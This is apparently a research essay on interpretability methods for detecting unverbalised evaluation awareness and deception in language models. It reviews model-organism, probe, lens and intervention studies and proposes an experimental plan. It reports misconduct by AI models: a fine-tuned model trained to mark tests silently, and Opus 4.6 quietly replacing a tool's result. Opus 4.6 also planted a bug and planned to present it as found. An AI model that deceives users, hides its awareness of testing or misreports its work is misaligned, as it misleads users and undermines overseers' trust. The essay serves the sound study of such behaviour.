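An AUC of 0.853 measures agreement between two readouts of the same model. Both readouts could miss the same cases or respond to the same misleading cue. Checking the readouts requires separate evidence of whether the model recognised a particular test.

The question matters because models can identify tests more often than they mention them. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

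### A model that marks tests silently

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model that provides such a check. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a family of models that add the sign § to their answers whenever they believe someone is testing them. They then trained the model to keep the sign in its answers but leave out any reasoning about tests or the sign.

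Changing the system prompt helped show what the sign meant. On a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5% of answers normally, in 94% when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation, and in none when it stated that this was not an evaluation. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, stating that this was not an evaluation lowered the rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, so the sign depends on more than the format of a question. Without such statements, though, it mostly appeared in response to exam-like cues rather than suspicious requests. It correlated fairly well with the original model's remarks about test questions (rank correlation 0.42), but not with that model's remarks about someone testing its intentions (−0.09).

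Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations, using ten probes, 22 ways of scoring the lens, and activation oracles, which are copies of a model that have been trained to answer questions about activations. They built all of these from the original model, so none had learned what the sign meant. The table shows AUCs at the position just before the model began to reason, where prediction worked best.

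| Prompts | Best probe | Best lens score | Lens score modelled on Anthropic's | Best activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning questions | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench, a benchmark of test recognition | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.702 |
| Prompts with signs of a test | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.531 | 0.632 |

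The lens had the highest median, but it also had the most versions to choose from, and the version closest to Anthropic's was barely better than chance. The results for reasoning questions are hard to interpret because the first word of those prompts ("Answer" or "Make") predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a readout could do well by detecting the type of question. None of the methods worked on the last set of prompts.

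The information may have been present even though the prediction was poor. Sampling another answer to the same prompt usually gave the same result, so the prompt largely determined whether the sign would appear. The prediction may have been poor because fine-tuning moved the relevant representation away from the directions that the original model used, or because the model linked the sign to exam-like formats in a way that the words "test" and "evaluation" don't capture.

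Steering and reading again gave different results. One of the ten probe directions, taken from prompts that described either a test or real use, had a median AUC of 0.485, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Adding it at several layers raised the rate of the sign on the harmful requests from 5% to 41%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 0.2%. A direction can therefore control a behaviour even if it does not predict which prompts will produce that behaviour.

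This also explains how the lens could matter in the blackmail scenario but perform poorly here. Removing its test-related directions changed behaviour in six versions of one scenario, which is evidence that the model uses those directions. Donnelly and colleagues tested whether readouts track recognition across many kinds of prompt, which requires the readouts to generalise.

### A word is not a plan

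A readout lists words without showing how they relate, so the same list can fit thoughts with different intents. For example, a list containing "leverage" and "shutdown" could come from the thought "I could use this to avoid shutdown" or from "someone might use this as leverage, and I shouldn't".

One of the audits of Opus 4.6 shows how easily a reader can assume a relation that the lens doesn't show. The model silently replaced a rigged calculator's wrong result with its own, and the lens showed "hiding" at the start of the tool call. The calculator had not yet returned its result, so there was nothing to hide, though the word could be mistaken for a plan to hide the replacement. Gurnee and colleagues trace the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

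Some words may also appear in the readout because the model is about to write them. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) used the lens to measure whether six models recognised danger. Just before each model answered, the researchers counted words in the readout related to refusal, risk and illegality, and compared 313 harmful requests with 320 harmless ones that contained alarming words. In four of the models, the count separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.97 or more. In a version of Qwen3-4B whose refusal direction had been removed, the AUC was 0.593. Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that this model hardly distinguishes danger internally. But removing the ability to refuse would also remove the words of an upcoming refusal from the readout, even if the model still recognised the danger.

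They also found models that seemed to recognise danger and answered anyway. Qwen3-1.7B had an AUC of 0.895 but gave harmful answers to 20% of the harmful requests. Those answers may have come mainly from requests the model failed to recognise, so the result doesn't establish that it recognised danger and still answered. A version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training had an AUC of 0.976 and a harmful-answer rate of 35%, but the automatic grader may have misclassified its detailed safe alternatives as harmful advice. The researchers note that their measure is correlational and that only interventions could show which layers cause refusals.

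A large attribution suggests that a feature contributed a lot to some output, but the researcher still has to determine what the feature represents and whether the output expresses a goal. For example, OpenAI's "provocative" feature made models write misaligned answers, but a model can write inflammatory text without having a goal. The choice of attribution target also matters, because removing the features behind a toxicity probe's score might not change the model's next word.

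### How far interventions answer the objection

Researchers usually test a claim about a model's intent by changing the relevant representation and observing whether the model's behavior changes as predicted. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, did this after using attribution graphs to find features in Qwen3-4B. In 100 prompts, they gave the model a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. They traced connections from words such as "private" and "confidential", and kept 112 features that were related to secrecy and could change the outcome.

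Suppressing the ten most common features made the model reveal the word in every case where it had kept it secret. Amplifying them made it conceal the word in only 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, and reveal the word in half of the cases where it had kept it secret. The interventions were very strong. Suppression subtracted five times a feature's activation, leaving it at minus four times its normal value, although such features are normally zero or positive. Suppressing the two most connected features revealed the word 100% of the time, while suppressing other pairs from the same top ten revealed it 46% of the time on average.

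These features clearly affect whether the model keeps a secret. But Lim and colleagues define deception as withholding information on explicit instruction, so the goal came from the prompt. A model that hides a password because its operator asked it to isn't necessarily trying to create a false belief. The experiment shows that the model uses these features when following an instruction to keep a secret, but it provides little evidence about deception that a model starts by itself.

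An intervention can also produce the predicted answer through the wrong mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted extra pathways in models and examined only interventions that had produced the expected answer. If removing the planted pathways reversed the answer, the intervention had worked through them. Comparing the changed activation with the most similar normal activations did not identify these cases. On a gender task with GPT-2, for example, this comparison had an AUC of 0.38, worse than chance, while a method that followed the effects into later layers and tested them causally scored 0.83. A successful intervention is therefore stronger evidence if researchers also check what happens between the changed activation and the output.

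Word directions from the lens may be too imprecise for this purpose. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* concludes from 25 prompts that the lens is more useful for reading Minerva-7B than for intervening in it. Erasing the direction of a false statement made 3 of the 25 answers worse, and the automatic judgement of whether the intervention worked was unreliable. Since 18 of the prompts presupposed a falsehood in the same way, the result may not extend to other kinds of deception.

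### What each method can contribute

| Method | Representation | Use | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Yes, if controls exclude format and topic | No | Only for the kinds of situation tested |
| Dictionary feature or verbal description | Suggests content to check | No | Only for the kinds of situation tested |
| Lens readout | Suggests content, as single words | Shows an average tendency, not the cause of one act | Needs separate tests |
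| Attribution on one prompt | Only through the features it ranks | A first-order estimate | One prompt at a time |
| Intervention | Only if researchers know what they changed | Yes, after checks on the route and on side effects | Only for the situations in which researchers repeat it |

The planted software bug is a good behaviour on which to combine them. In one audit, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase, decided to insert one, and planned to present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" where the model changed course and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. "Fake" is simply an accurate description of the bug. To show that the model intended to mislead the user, researchers could proceed as follows:

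1. Build a matched set of runs in which the user openly asks for a planted bug, for example to test a scanner. Both sets contain a fake bug, but only one contains an attempt to hide it.
2. Look for activations that separate the two sets before the model writes its report, using probes, features and the lens. Test the result on new codebases and on harmless falsehoods such as sarcasm and fiction.
3. Take two possible reports, one that presents the bug as found and one that admits to planting it. Use the gradient of the difference in their log-probabilities to rank the candidate features, then measure the top-ranked ones, and a sample of the rest, by exact patching.
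4. Replace the selected activations with their values from the open runs. If they help to produce the concealment, the model should admit more often that it planted the bug. Changing equally many other features should not have this effect, and the model's coding ability should stay the same.
5. Repeat the test where the temptation is similar but the words are different, such as when a model edits its own performance score. Also vary the incentive, for example by telling the model that the user will check every bug.

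The incentives help distinguish a plan from a habit. If the model conceals the bug to get credit for it, concealment should become less common when it can't succeed, and the activations from step 2 should change with it. If the model presents every bug as a discovery regardless of what the user knows, a learned style of reporting is the better explanation.

Partial success would support a narrower claim. If the activations separate the two sets of runs but patching has no effect, researchers could say that the activations encoded the fact that the user didn't know about the bug. If patching works on only one codebase, they could say that this information affected the model's report on that codebase.

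The experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 covers part of step 4, because removing word directions related to ethics made the model's reports about planted bugs less honest. Evidence of an intent to mislead would require the opposite result, in which removing a representation of the concealment makes the model tell the user what it did.
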